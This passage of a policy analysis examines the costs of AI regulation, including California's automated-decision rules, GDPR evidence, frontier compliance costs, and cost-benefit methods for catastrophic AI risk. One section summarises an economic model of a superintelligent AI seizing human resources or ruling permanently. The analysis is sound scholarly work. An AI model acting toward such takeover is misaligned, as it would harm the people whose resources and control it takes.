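| First-year cost of those rules | $835 million | $143 million |
| First-year cost of the whole package | $3.5 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Ten-year cost of the whole package | $9.7 billion | $4.8 billion |
| Ten-year benefit from less cybercrime | $186 billion | $282 billion |
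| Monetised benefit of the rules on automated decisions | None | None |

The estimate fell from $835 million to $143 million entirely because the California Privacy Protection Agency counted fewer businesses. Multiplying 5,233 businesses by the original $27,342 gives $143 million, so the agency kept the cost per business and lowered the share of businesses it counted from an average of 58% to 10%. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* attributes the 10% to the agency's "knowledge and expertise". The widely reported 83% saving therefore comes from replacing one guess with another. In LAist's *California regulator weakens AI rules*, critics say employers could avoid the rules by claiming that a tool only advises a human manager, so the true share may also depend on how companies describe their software.

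Some of the estimated saving on the rest of the package comes from changes in timing and assumptions rather than lighter rules. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Key Changes to Upcoming AI, Risk Assessment, and Cybersecurity Regulations* (2025) reported a 64% fall in first-year costs and noted that companies would have more time to prepare for audits. Spreading the audits over three years postpones part of the cost beyond the first year. The agency also decided that every business should already be using a recognised security framework, which shortens an audit by 30%, so it counted that work in the baseline instead of as a cost of the rules. This may be the better assumption, but it lowers the estimate without reducing what companies spend.

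The agency's revised estimate of the ten-year benefit rose by half, even though it had weakened the rules and delayed the audits. The most likely reason is that the ten-year period now starts and ends a year later. The benefit in the tenth year rose from $66.3 billion to $111 billion, or 67%, which is close to the faulty 66% growth rate for data breaches. The agency seems to have kept the error that the Chamber's consultants had reported, and a further year of compounding added more to the estimate than the changes to the rules took away.

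No one calculated what Californians lost when the agency narrowed the rules on automated decisions. On the economists' assumptions, the original version would have cost about $2.5 billion over ten years, while the agency estimated the cost of the final version at $448 million. The difference is a little over $5 a year for each Californian. Narrowing the rules was a mistake on economic grounds if the broader version would have prevented more harm than that, such as wrongful refusals of jobs or loans. Without an estimate of this harm, the agency could not make the comparison.

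The cost estimate contributed to the retreat, but its influence is hard to separate from other pressures. The governor and legislators also argued that the agency had no legal authority to regulate AI, and LAist reported that two leaders seen as favouring consumers had left. The same board had accepted the $3.5 billion estimate before the political campaign began, which suggests the figure mattered mainly because opponents could quote it. According to the California Privacy Protection Agency, the state approved the final rules in September 2025 and they took effect on 1 January 2026, though the rules on automated decisions have a later deadline.

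### State AI laws and fiscal notes

The best-known state measures on AI safety began as bills, so California's requirement for an economic assessment did not apply to them. California's SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have made developers of the largest AI models take precautions against catastrophe. Its successor, SB 53, requires frontier developers to publish their safety plans, and New York's RAISE Act is similar. Colorado's AI Act deals mainly with discrimination by automated systems.

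State legislatures, like Congress, usually get only a budget estimate. It appears in a fiscal note or a committee's analysis and covers government costs such as staff to receive reports and lawyers to enforce the law. A law can appear to cost almost nothing if an existing attorney general's office enforces it, even when companies have to spend heavily to comply. A new inspectorate would raise the cost to the state but might prevent more harm.

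A California agency that writes a regulation with an impact above $50 million must estimate its effects on businesses, jobs and investment, and compare alternatives. This requirement did not apply to the duties in SB 53 because the legislature wrote them.

The lack of such estimates also affects later analyses. Behnke and colleagues expected the yearly cost of California's rules to fall as other places adopted similar laws, such as Colorado's act, because companies would already be doing some of the work. This is the correct way to measure the cost of one additional rule, but someone still has to count the cost of the shared work. Colorado made its law through a bill, so costs that Californian economists attribute to Colorado may not appear in any official total.

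## How close do the estimates come to what such rules cost in practice?

Officials in Britain, the EU and the United States estimated compliance costs before any company had to comply. Some of the rules never took effect, and most of the others are too new for anyone to have measured their costs. The nearest available evidence comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which took effect in May 2018. Economists have studied it closely, and it is the Productivity Commission's main example of regulation that slowed innovation.

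### What the GDPR did to data, investment and apps

The Productivity Commission reports that European firms cut their data storage by 26% relative to American firms, that investment in technology ventures fell by 24%, and that the number of new apps halved. Each figure comes from a different study, and some are more reliable than others.

The storage figure is based on the best data. In *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024) compared firms operating only in the EU with similar firms operating only in the United States, using seven years of records from a large cloud-computing provider with tens of thousands of business customers. Two years after the GDPR took effect, the European firms stored 25.7% less data than the American ones and used 15.4% less computing.

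The researchers also used changes in firms' mix of storage and computing to infer that the GDPR had the same effect as a 22.4% rise in the price of data. But data makes up only 23% of what firms spend on storing and processing information, and that spending is a small part of their total costs.

| Cost | Increase due to the GDPR |
|---|---|
| Data | 22.4% |
| Storing and processing information | 3.9% |
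| All production, software firms | 0.62% |
| All production, service firms | 0.16% |
| All production, manufacturers | 0.08% |

Across the industries they studied, this comes to €18.1 billion a year. The Productivity Commission cites the fall in storage but not these costs. It may not have had them, because the researchers revised their paper two months after the Commission reported. The €18.1 billion estimate leaves out multinationals, any effect on innovation and the value of better privacy.

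The evidence on investment covers a shorter period. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) compares deals in the EU with deals elsewhere. Monthly deals in the EU fell by 26.1% relative to the United States, according to *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), a summary by the journal's publisher, INFORMS. The data end in April 2019, less than a year after the law took effect, and the fall was largest in the first six months. This kind of comparison can also exaggerate the loss. If an investor moves a deal from Berlin to Boston, the gap between the two places grows by two deals, but Europe loses only one.

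Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, used a stricter test. They compared data-heavy industries with others on both sides of the Atlantic, so that a general slump in European investment would not distort the result. In the data-heavy European industries, funding rounds with American investors and no European ones fell by 19.2% in relative terms. The effect on investment therefore seems real, at least for this kind of deal.

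The Productivity Commission also argues that the mere threat of regulation can hold back innovation. Evidence from the GDPR gives this limited support. Jia, Jin and Wagman found much smaller effects in the two years between when the law passed and when it took effect, although deals for consumer businesses had already fallen.

The app figure is the weakest. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and the arrival of new ones fell by 47.2%. The law applies to any app that handles Europeans' personal data, wherever the developer is based, so the researchers struggled to find unaffected apps for comparison.

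In a reply published by the University of Oxford (2022), critics argued that Google had removed most of the missing apps itself. Google carried out its first large purge of outdated apps in 2018, and more than 116,000 disappeared on a single day in March, well before the GDPR took effect. Apple had always removed old apps, and its store lost about a tenth of its apps in the quarters after the GDPR, much as it had before.

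The purge explains the loss of old apps better than the shortage of new ones, although the critics suggest that Google's stricter vetting also kept some new apps out. The rules certainly did some damage. Janßen and colleagues surveyed 650 German developers, and one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs. One in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already built. These effects look much smaller than the headline figures, but the survey could not reach developers who had already left the business.

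*Economic Research on Privacy Regulation*, a review of the GDPR literature, concludes that most studies document harm to firms and some find objective improvements in privacy. The Productivity Commission summarises only the harm, though it warns in a note that most of the evidence is short-term and that the effects may have faded as firms adapted.

### How far a privacy law resembles duties on AI developers

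The GDPR affects more than 20 million firms. It makes personal data more expensive to use and can also reduce revenue. Of the German developers who relied on advertising, 38% said they earned less under it. Many of the firms that gave up were probably small firms with little money to spare. Demirer and colleagues found that the cost of data rose less for larger firms.

The American laws on frontier developers apply to very few companies. New York's law covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but not those that only use such models or build products on them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). California's SB 53 has the same computing threshold and adds duties for developers with revenue above $500 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses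 Need to Know About California’s AI Safety Law*. Almost none of the start-ups and app makers in the GDPR studies would have had duties under either law.

The GDPR studies are a much better guide to rules that reach ordinary businesses, such as the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems or the guardrails that the Productivity Commission opposed. It would be a mistake to use them as evidence against safety duties for a handful of developers. Small firms could still bear some of the cost of those duties indirectly, because a rule that delayed a new model or kept it out of a country would affect everyone who builds on it, but the GDPR studies don't measure anything similar.

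### What frontier developers spend

The most detailed estimate for frontier developers comes from a nonprofit, in The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023). It covers the European Parliament's draft duties for general-purpose models, which the nonprofit considered the heaviest then under negotiation. It assumed that each model would need five extra staff for at least three months of internal testing, at San Francisco salaries. For the smallest model it considered, the cost is:

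internal testing €362,500 + outside evaluation €101,162 + documents and quality system €360,000 = €823,662

Larger models need longer tests and are more likely to fail the first outside evaluation, but the cost of compliance rises much more slowly than the cost of the model.

| Computing used in training | Investment in the model | Compliance cost | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | €61 million | €0.8 million | 1.34% |
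| 10²⁵ operations | €234 million | €1.0 million | 0.42% |
| GPT-4 (about 2 × 10²⁵) | €457 million | €1.0 million | 0.22% |
| 10²⁶ operations | €1,993 million | €1.4 million | 0.07% |

The Future Society wanted stricter rules, so it had an interest in a low figure, and one of its choices lowers the percentages. It counted the full price of the chips against a single model, although a developer can reuse them. If it had assigned only a tenth of the hardware cost to the largest model, compliance costs would rise from 0.07% to about 0.6% of the investment. The figure for documents and quality systems comes from the European Commission's 2021 analysis, which dealt with ordinary products. But these costs are so small relative to the investment that even a large error would not change the conclusion.

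The estimate leaves out the cost of delay, which could be much larger. If a developer has €1,993 million tied up in a model and could earn 10% a year on that money elsewhere, each month of waiting costs about €17 million, or twelve times the whole compliance bill. Whether the rules cause any delay depends on whether developers can run the tests alongside development and on what happens when a model fails them. The cost of a binding safety standard would depend mainly on these two factors, which can't be worked out from estimates of staff time.

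In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025) asked several AI models to read the bill and estimate the hours needed to comply. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and 280 to 1,600 in each later year. At a hypothetical $200 an hour, the first year would cost $214,000 to $562,000, at most 0.6% of the $100 million training cost at which the bill was meant to apply. Rinehart considers the bill burdensome, but these are small sums for a frontier developer. They are also based on language models' guesses about an early version that required outside audits. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the law, amended in March 2026, takes effect in January 2027, so nobody has yet paid to comply with it.

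California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, but no developer appears to have published its compliance costs. They are probably low. The law dropped several demanding parts of the vetoed SB 1047, including yearly outside audits and the ability to shut a model down completely, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote that much of its compliance document reflects practices it had followed for years, and that other developers had adopted similar ones. The law's main benefit may therefore be to stop developers from abandoning these practices under commercial pressure. An estimate would leave out that benefit if its baseline assumed the practices would continue without the law.

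There is no published cost figure for the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models either. The European Commission has been able to enforce the duties behind the code only since 2 August 2026. According to Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, it can now demand documents, run its own evaluations and ask for corrections. She adds that developers still partly decide what compliance means, so they have some control over what they spend. Nagrath (2026), in *The EU AI Act’s Costs to American Innovation*, warns of significant compliance costs and possible fines for American firms.

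Developers' budgets are also much larger than they were at the time of the 2023 estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports that Anthropic alone has committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing. Even if The Future Society's figure were a hundred times too low, an evaluation team's salaries would be a tiny fraction of that commitment.

### What industry says small firms will pay

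In *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, Bonefeld-Dahl (2026) wrote that a company with 50 workers and a high-risk product could face initial costs of €320,000 to €600,000 under the AI Act and up to €150,000 a year afterwards. She heads DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for technology companies, and was asking the EU to postpone the high-risk rules. Those rules did not yet apply, so her figures are forecasts.

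Her references show that much of the evidence is old. The €320,000 comes from the 2021 study behind the European Commission's figures, and that study assumed a company twice as large. She also writes that compliance could take up to 40% of a small firm's profits and reduce AI investment by 20%, and the headline gives a total of €31 billion. All three numbers match the disputed 2021 estimate by the Center for Data Innovation. The €31 billion covered five years, or about €6 billion a year, but the article puts the yearly cost of the AI Act at €3.3 billion.

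The newer €600,000 figure combines three figures from a 2025 study by the German AI Association: €300,000 in yearly operating costs, more than €200,000 for certification and €100,000 for staff. Yearly operating costs are not an initial cost, and if they really are €300,000, the article's €150,000 for later years is too low. The sums may still be the right order of magnitude for a firm that has to build a quality system from scratch, but repeating the 2021 figures adds no evidence for them.

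Bonefeld-Dahl's examples are more informative than her totals. One manufacturer kept losing production at night because animals set off the safety barriers around its machines. It developed an AI camera to tell animals from people, looked at what the AI Act required and abandoned the project. No compliance-cost estimate would count this loss, but the camera also shows why the rules exist, since mistaking a worker for an animal could get someone killed.

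### Which way official forecasts err

American officials often estimate paperwork costs by personal judgement. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 200 such estimates. One was too low by as much as $270 million and another was too high by more than 12 million hours, according to *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025). Industry groups told the Commerce Department that its estimate of 5,000 hours for the frontier reporting rule was far too low, but they had an incentive to argue that the rule was burdensome.

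To test his suspicion that officials systematically underestimate costs, Rinehart asked three AI models to act as compliance officers. For the reporting rule, the official figure comes to 333 hours per company if 15 companies share the work. ChatGPT estimated 280 hours, Grok 380 and Claude 1,140. The models' cost estimates for later years were mostly higher than the official ones, but their first-year estimates varied too much to show a consistent bias. Rinehart's own totals for California are about ten times too high. He puts the ten-year cost of the rules on automated decisions at $18 billion to $28 billion. The official figures he starts from are $835 million in the first year and $125 million to $250 million in each later year, which total $1.8 billion to $2.8 billion at his discount rate of 2%.

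Better evidence comes from older rules whose costs were later measured. In *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (2000), the economists Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson compared forecasts with results for 28 rules, mostly American ones on pollution and safety at work. Officials had overestimated the total cost of 14 rules and underestimated only 3. For most of these rules, they overestimated the cost per unit about as often as they underestimated it. Their totals were too high mainly because the rules had less effect than they had expected. This was partly because some firms didn't comply and partly because officials had misjudged the baseline. The economists noted that officials had probably overestimated the benefits for the same reason.

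The AI estimates depend on similar guesses about how much a rule will change, such as the EU's high-risk share or the proportion of Californian businesses covered. On this evidence, their totals are more likely to be too high than too low. But the GDPR resembles AI rules more closely than a limit on factory emissions does, and the official forecast underestimated its costs. When the European Commission proposed the law in 2012, it expected businesses to save about €2.3 billion a year in administrative costs, because one set of rules would replace many national ones. Demirer and colleagues later estimated that the law raised production costs by €18.1 billion a year. The two figures measure different things, and legislators changed the text in between, but the Commission did not forecast that firms would store a quarter less data.

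## Can cost-benefit analysis represent a small chance of catastrophe?

All the estimates so far leave out the largest benefit an AI safety rule could have, which is a lower chance of catastrophe. Economists have a standard way to include it. They multiply the fall in the probability of a disaster by the loss it would cause:

net benefit = (p₀ − p₁) × L − C

Here p₀ is the probability of the disaster without the rule, p₁ is the probability with it, L is the monetary loss if it happens, and C is the rule's cost minus its other benefits. If a rule cuts the chance of a £100 billion disaster from 3% to 2%, its expected benefit is £1 billion, even though it has a 99% chance of making no difference.

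Analysts rarely know p₀ − p₁ for a new danger. A breakeven analysis turns the formula round and asks how large the reduction must be for the rule to pay for itself:

p₀ − p₁ = C ÷ L

Officials then only have to judge whether the true reduction is probably above or below that number.

### The value of a statistical life

Most of L in a catastrophe comes from deaths, so the analyst needs a monetary value for them. Officials use the value of a statistical life, which comes from what people pay for small reductions in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay £20 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay £2 million to prevent one expected death. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) gives the value used by American agencies as $10 million or more. The British calculations below assume £2 million, and a higher value would make every rule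 easier to justify.

This price per life may not hold for mass death. Economists infer it from the small sums people trade against small risks, and nobody can keep paying at the same rate as the risk grows. Jones calculates that at $10 million a life, an American should be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of death, which is more than the average yearly income of $85,000. People could spread that payment over decades, but they could not pay $1 million to avoid a 10% chance.

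The price could also be too low. It treats 670,000 deaths in one disaster as if they were 670,000 separate accidents, though a disaster on that scale would also wreck hospitals, supply chains and public order. It counts human extinction as exactly twice as bad as the death of half of humanity, because it assigns no value to the people who would otherwise have been born. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) replaces the price with a similar number for the loss of civilisation or the natural world, but describes that number only as "presumably very big". Any total for extinction therefore extrapolates far beyond the evidence.

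### A breakeven test of the British options

The strictest option in the UK's 2023 analysis, a central AI regulator, had a net cost of £7.5 billion over ten years, mostly from compliance by ordinary firms. The preferred option, a duty on existing regulators, had a net cost of £351 million. The table shows how much each option would have to reduce the ten-year probability of a disaster to break even, assuming a British population of 67 million.

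| Deaths in Britain | Loss at £2 million each | Reduction needed: central regulator | Reduction needed: duty on regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | £20 billion | 38 percentage points | 1.8 points |
| 100,000 | £200 billion | 3.8 points | 0.18 points |
| 670,000 (1%) | £1.34 trillion | 0.56 points | 0.026 points |
| 67 million (all) | £134 trillion | 0.0056 points (1 in 18,000) | 0.00026 points (1 in 380,000) |

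Only very large disasters could justify the central regulator on these grounds alone. For a disaster that killed 1% of the population, whether the regulator breaks even also depends on how likely the disaster would be without the rule. If the ten-year probability is 5%, the regulator must remove about a ninth of the risk to break even. If it is 1%, the regulator must remove more than half, and if it is 0.5%, even removing all of the risk would not be enough.

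The test omits deaths abroad, injuries, economic damage, future generations and everyday harms such as discrimination. Counting these would make the rule look better, but the test also omits costs that officials did not price, such as slower innovation, which would make it look worse. The test cannot show whether a British regulator could reduce the risk at all. Officials had copied the regulator's rules from a draft EU law that was not designed for frontier models, and a disaster caused by a model trained abroad could still reach Britain.

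A rule aimed at a few frontier developers would break even with a much smaller reduction in risk. If it cost £100 million over ten years, it would need to reduce the probability of the 1% disaster by 1 in 13,400. The £100 million is illustrative because officials never costed such a rule.

### Estimates of the risk from AI

The best-known estimates come from surveys. Jones cites a survey by Grace and colleagues of more than 2,500 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Their median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, and the averages were above 10%. These figures are not limited to the next ten years, and AI researchers are not necessarily good at forecasting the technology's effects. Even so, the estimates are far above the breakeven points for extinction. If a tenth of a 5% risk fell within the decade, the central regulator would need to remove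 only about 1/90 of it to break even.

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose a more systematic method in *Dark Speculation*. They argue that analysts can't yet list the possible AI disasters, let alone assign probabilities to them, and that people tend to expect only the kinds of disaster they have already seen. They base the method on an American programme that makes insurers estimate their losses from invented terrorist attacks. One scenario specified the street corner in Atlanta where a car bomb was placed, the amount of radioactive caesium inside it and the wind speed.

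For AI, one team would write detailed scenarios, and a separate team of insurance underwriters would estimate how likely and how costly each one was. The total loss over a period is the sum of the losses from all the disasters that occur in it. The two teams would repeat the exercise as they imagined new events. Carpenter and colleagues want the teams to be independent, and argue that detailed scenarios can also reduce excessive pessimism, because an implausible story is easier to recognise once someone spells out each step.

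This proposal is sensible, but it describes how to produce estimates and does not supply one that a finance ministry could use. Underwriters normally check their judgement against past claims, and there are none for a disaster that has never happened. Assessing a rule also requires an estimate of how much it would reduce the risk, which surveys of the overall danger do not provide.

Some economists doubt that the danger is as large as the surveys suggest. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson 2026) models an AI that is far stronger than humans, cares nothing for their welfare and wants their resources. Even such an AI may not take everything. If people can flee to a rival AI, taking too much drives away future income. If they can't flee, a patient AI gains more by leaving them productive, much as a settled dictator does better than a roving bandit. The worst outcome in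 the model requires a short-sighted AI that people can neither punish nor escape.

Thompson's argument is a reason to give extinction a lower probability than total loss of control. But the AI needs people only while their work is worth more to it than the land and energy they use, and a superintelligence might soon find ways to meet its goals with fewer resources. Permanent rule by a machine would also be a catastrophe, though a calculation based on deaths would not count it as a loss. The model does not cover people using AI to attack others.

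### When nobody can measure the probability

Many theorists say that such dangers involve deep uncertainty, in which no probability deserves confidence. If so, analysts have no reliable probability to put into the expected-value formula. Some computer scientists have concluded that governments should leave these risks out of policy. A reply in Lawfare, an online publication on law and security, objects that these scientists overlook a long history of regulating other uncertain risks. Leaving a risk out also amounts to confidently estimating its probability as zero.

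Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis*, rejects for practical purposes the idea of deep uncertainty. Someone who takes the New York subway may say that no one can know the probability of a terrorist attack that day, but their decision to travel shows that they think it is low. Decision theorists add the Dutch book argument, which holds that a person whose choices don't fit any consistent set of probabilities can be led to accept a series of bets that is certain to lose money. Critics reply that people can refuse to bet. Phillips-Robins answers that a policymaker can't refuse to decide, because doing nothing is also a choice.

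He is right that every decision implies something about the probability, but the implied number may be a poor estimate. A minister who rejects the central regulator has implied that it would reduce the risk of the 1% disaster by less than 0.56 percentage points, and may have no evidence for this. A breakeven analysis is useful here because it makes the implied judgement visible without presenting it as a measurement.

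Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, describes methods that need less information. The simplest asks officials for the best case worth considering, the worst case worth considering, and a number α between 0 and 1 for how pessimistic they want to be. Each option's score is:

α × (expected result in the worst case) + (1 − α) × (expected result in the best case)

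Suppose the optimistic view is that AI will cause no disaster, and the pessimistic view is that it has a 5% chance of causing the £1.34 trillion one, an expected loss of £67 billion. A £7.5 billion rule would halve that chance. The results in billions of pounds are:

| | Optimistic view | Pessimistic view |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0 | −67 |
| Rule | −7.5 | −41 |
| Rule that also forfeits £20 billion of AI's benefits if AI is safe | −27.5 | −41 |

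The rule scores better if α is above 0.22. If it also forfeits £20 billion of benefits, α must be above 0.51. Farber stresses that the method protects against missing a very good outcome as well as suffering a very bad one.

Ministers and journalists can follow the arithmetic, but the result depends on who chooses the worst case. If the pessimistic estimate is a 1% chance instead of 5%, halving it is worth only £6.7 billion, and the £7.5 billion rule fails at every value of α. Officials can therefore determine whether the rule passes when they decide which warnings are "worth considering".

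Analysts using a method developed by RAND, an American research institute, test a policy under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions rather than just two cases. They look for the conditions in which it fails, redesign it and repeat the process. They aim for a policy that does tolerably well in most futures, even if it is not the best in any. Another approach is to rule out any option that leaves the chance of a given disaster above a fixed limit, then choose the cheapest of the rest. This avoids putting a monetary value on the disaster, but someone still has to choose the limit and estimate the chance.

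Farber concludes that no single method is best for every case and asks agencies to say which one they used and why. Following even this modest advice would have improved the British analysis, where officials left existential risk out of their comparison without explaining why.

### Why extreme outcomes can dominate the sum

Even when analysts have some idea of the probabilities, they may get the wrong answer if they ignore the least likely outcomes. Weitzman showed this for climate change, using distributions with fat tails, in which probability falls slowly as outcomes get worse. The invented figures below show why the speed of that fall matters.

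| Deaths | Probability falls quickly | Expected deaths | Probability falls slowly | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 100 | 1% | 100 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 10 | 0.2% | 200 |
| 1 million | 0.0001% | 1 | 0.04% | 400 |
| 10 million | 0.000001% | 0.1 | 0.008% | 800 |

The first two rows account for almost all of the total when the probability falls quickly, but when it falls slowly, each row adds more than the one before, so the total depends mostly on where the analyst stops.

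Weitzman argued that fat tails are natural for unprecedented dangers. Past experience is a poor guide to events far outside it, so a careful analyst has to assign some probability to very bad outcomes. He took 22 studies of how much carbon dioxide would warm the climate, added the effect of gases released by thawing soils, and estimated a 5% chance of more than 10°C of eventual warming and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. He called these figures "wildly uncertain", but thought no other method was clearly better.

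Weitzman's formal result is stronger. People value an extra pound more when they are poorer, and in a terrible enough future they would value it enormously. With fat tails, the expected value of having a little more in such a future becomes infinite, so society should give up almost anything today to secure it. Weitzman avoided this conclusion by putting a finite value on civilisation, but the recommended policy then depends heavily on that value, which nobody knows.

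Nordhaus (2010) replied that the result holds only under limited conditions on the structure of the uncertainty and how strongly people dislike risk. This matters for AI because a loss measured in the lives of people now alive has a maximum, £134 trillion in the British example, so the expected benefit of a rule can't be infinite. But the practical warning still applies. An analysis that considers only fraud, accidents and discrimination leaves out unlikely catastrophes, which may account for most of the expected loss from a danger like AI.

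### Disasters that are decades away

Discounting reduces the value of preventing later disasters. At the 3.5% annual rate British officials used, a loss in ten years counts for 71% of its full value, and the breakeven point for the 1% disaster rises from 0.56 to 0.79 points. A loss in a hundred years counts for about 3%, so the central regulator would have to reduce the chance of extinction by 1 in 570 to break even, instead of 1 in 18,000.

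Economists have partly addressed the problem of discounting distant harms. Farber reports a consensus in favour of discount rates that decline over time, as a hedge against the possibility that later generations are poorer than expected. Weitzman found that fat tails can easily outweigh the effect of discounting. Discounting is also a less serious problem for AI than for climate change, because much of the concern about AI is about the next two decades. Uncertainty about the probability of catastrophe changes the result far more than any plausible discount rate does.

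### Could a tiny probability justify anything?

If the loss is large enough, even a very small chance of preventing it seems to justify a huge cost. Philosophers call the extreme case Pascal's mugging. A stranger promises an astronomical reward in exchange for your wallet, and a naive calculation favors handing it over because the promise has a tiny chance of being true. In *Rules for Robots*, Broughel warns that cost-benefit analysis has this weakness for existential risks, because "almost any cost can appear worth bearing".

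The worry is much weaker if the analyst counts only people now alive. On the British figures, a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of extinction is worth £134 million, or £2 a person, the same as removing a one-in-a-million risk of death from any other cause. A one-in-a-billion reduction is worth only £134,000.

The estimated benefits become enormous when analysts include future generations. If a trillion people might one day live, and each life counts for £2 million, reducing the chance of losing them all by one in a billion is worth £2 billion. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, consider this kind of argument unusable for a democratic government because it would require extreme sacrifices from present citizens. They argue that it is also unnecessary, since ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes than governments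 do now.

Another safeguard is to apply the same reasoning to the risks a rule might add. A rule that might reduce the risk of catastrophe by one in a billion might also raise it by one in a billion, for example by giving a less careful country the lead. At that scale no one can tell which effect is larger, so the calculation isn't useful. Anyone arguing for a rule should therefore identify a danger, explain how the rule would reduce it, and give some reason to think the effect is well above the scale at which people can only guess. Phillips-Robins similarly wants agencies to justify such figures in detail in writing.

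### How much Jones would spend

Jones, an economist at Stanford, has made the most complete attempt to apply these tools to AI. He asks what share of its income a society should spend each year to reduce the risk of extinction, if people care only about their own lives. His condition for the best share, s, is:

s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness of spending × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is the value of an average American's remaining years divided by yearly consumption, or about $10 million ÷ $56,000 ≈ 180. With a 1% risk and an effectiveness of 0.01, which Jones considers low, the product is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 1.8%, so society should spend about 1.8% of GDP.

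This sum takes effectiveness as given, although it changes with the amount spent. In the full model, Jones assumes that AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone at the end of a ten-year period, that spending could remove at most half of this risk, and that one whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.67%. He then changes one assumption at a time:

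| Assumption changed | Best yearly spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Jones also ran ten million simulations with values drawn at random, including risks between 0% and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the simulations, but zero in a third. When he allowed risks of up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%, and the share of simulations in which spending nothing was best fell to 13%.

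If the risk is 0.1% instead of 1% and nothing else changes, optimal spending in Jones's model falls to zero, because even the first dollar reduces the risk too little to be worth spending. Jones's result therefore depends on the risk being reasonably large and on spending being reasonably effective at reducing it.

Jones's weakest assumption is about how much spending would reduce the risk from AI. No one has evidence of what spending a year's GDP would do, and Jones does not claim to have any. He draws the effect at random from between 0% and 99%, which reflects ignorance but also assumes that spending is quite likely to be fairly effective. At the baseline share of GDP, the United States would spend more than $4 trillion a year, and it is hard to see how safety research could use that much. The comparison with the pandemic that led him to the question is also loose. Americans gave up nearly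 4% of GDP when the mortality risk was about 0.3%, but he accepts that there is little reason to think this was the right amount.

The model can't show which rules to adopt, since it assumes that AI will arrive anyway and covers only spending on making it safer, but it does give a sense of scale. The net cost of Britain's central regulator, spread over ten years, would be roughly 0.03% of GDP a year. Jones could be wrong by a factor of thirty and still recommend spending many times that much. If the regulator was a bad idea, that was because it would have done little about the largest risks, not because preventing them is worth less than £7.5 billion.

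### Deaths caused by the cost of regulation

Regulation can also cause deaths. When a rule makes people poorer, they spend less on things that keep them safe, such as healthier food or home security. According to *Important question*, an article by Broughel for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, the free-market think tank where he works, about $75 million of lost income leads to one death. On that estimate, a rule that costs more than $75 million for each life it saves causes more deaths than it prevents.

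In Broughel's example, a rule costs $1 billion now and saves 50 lives in five years. The cost causes about 13 deaths by lowering incomes. Three-quarters of the money would otherwise have been invested at 7% a year, so the loss keeps growing, while the income loss that causes one death grows by only 2% a year. Broughel concludes that after about ten years the rule has caused more deaths than it prevented. His numbers don't seem to support this. After ten years the loss is $1.7 billion and one death results from every $91 million lost, so the total is 19 deaths. It reaches 50 only after about 33 years. The example also leaves out the substantial amount that the people saved by the rule would have earned and invested by then.

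The principle behind Broughel's test is sound, but the test adds little to an ordinary cost-benefit test. At an exchange rate of $1.30 to the pound, the £7.5 billion cost of the central regulator would cause about 130 deaths. To break even at £2 million a life, the regulator has to prevent 3,750 expected deaths. Adding the 130 deaths raises the required reduction in the probability of the 1% disaster from 0.56 to 0.58 percentage points. Broughel's test mainly rejects rules that are very expensive for each life they save, and those would fail the ordinary test anyway.

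### Benefits lost through delay

A more serious objection is that regulation would slow the progress of AI. McGinnis (2022), in *The Folly of Regulating against AI's Existential Threat*, argues that it would do so because regulators can't tell which lines of research are dangerous. He adds that national rules might give hostile states an advantage, and that international rules would fail because no country could verify what others were doing. He would subsidise safer kinds of AI instead. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, quote him as saying that the benefits of AI are certain and that there is no consensus that the existential risks are real.

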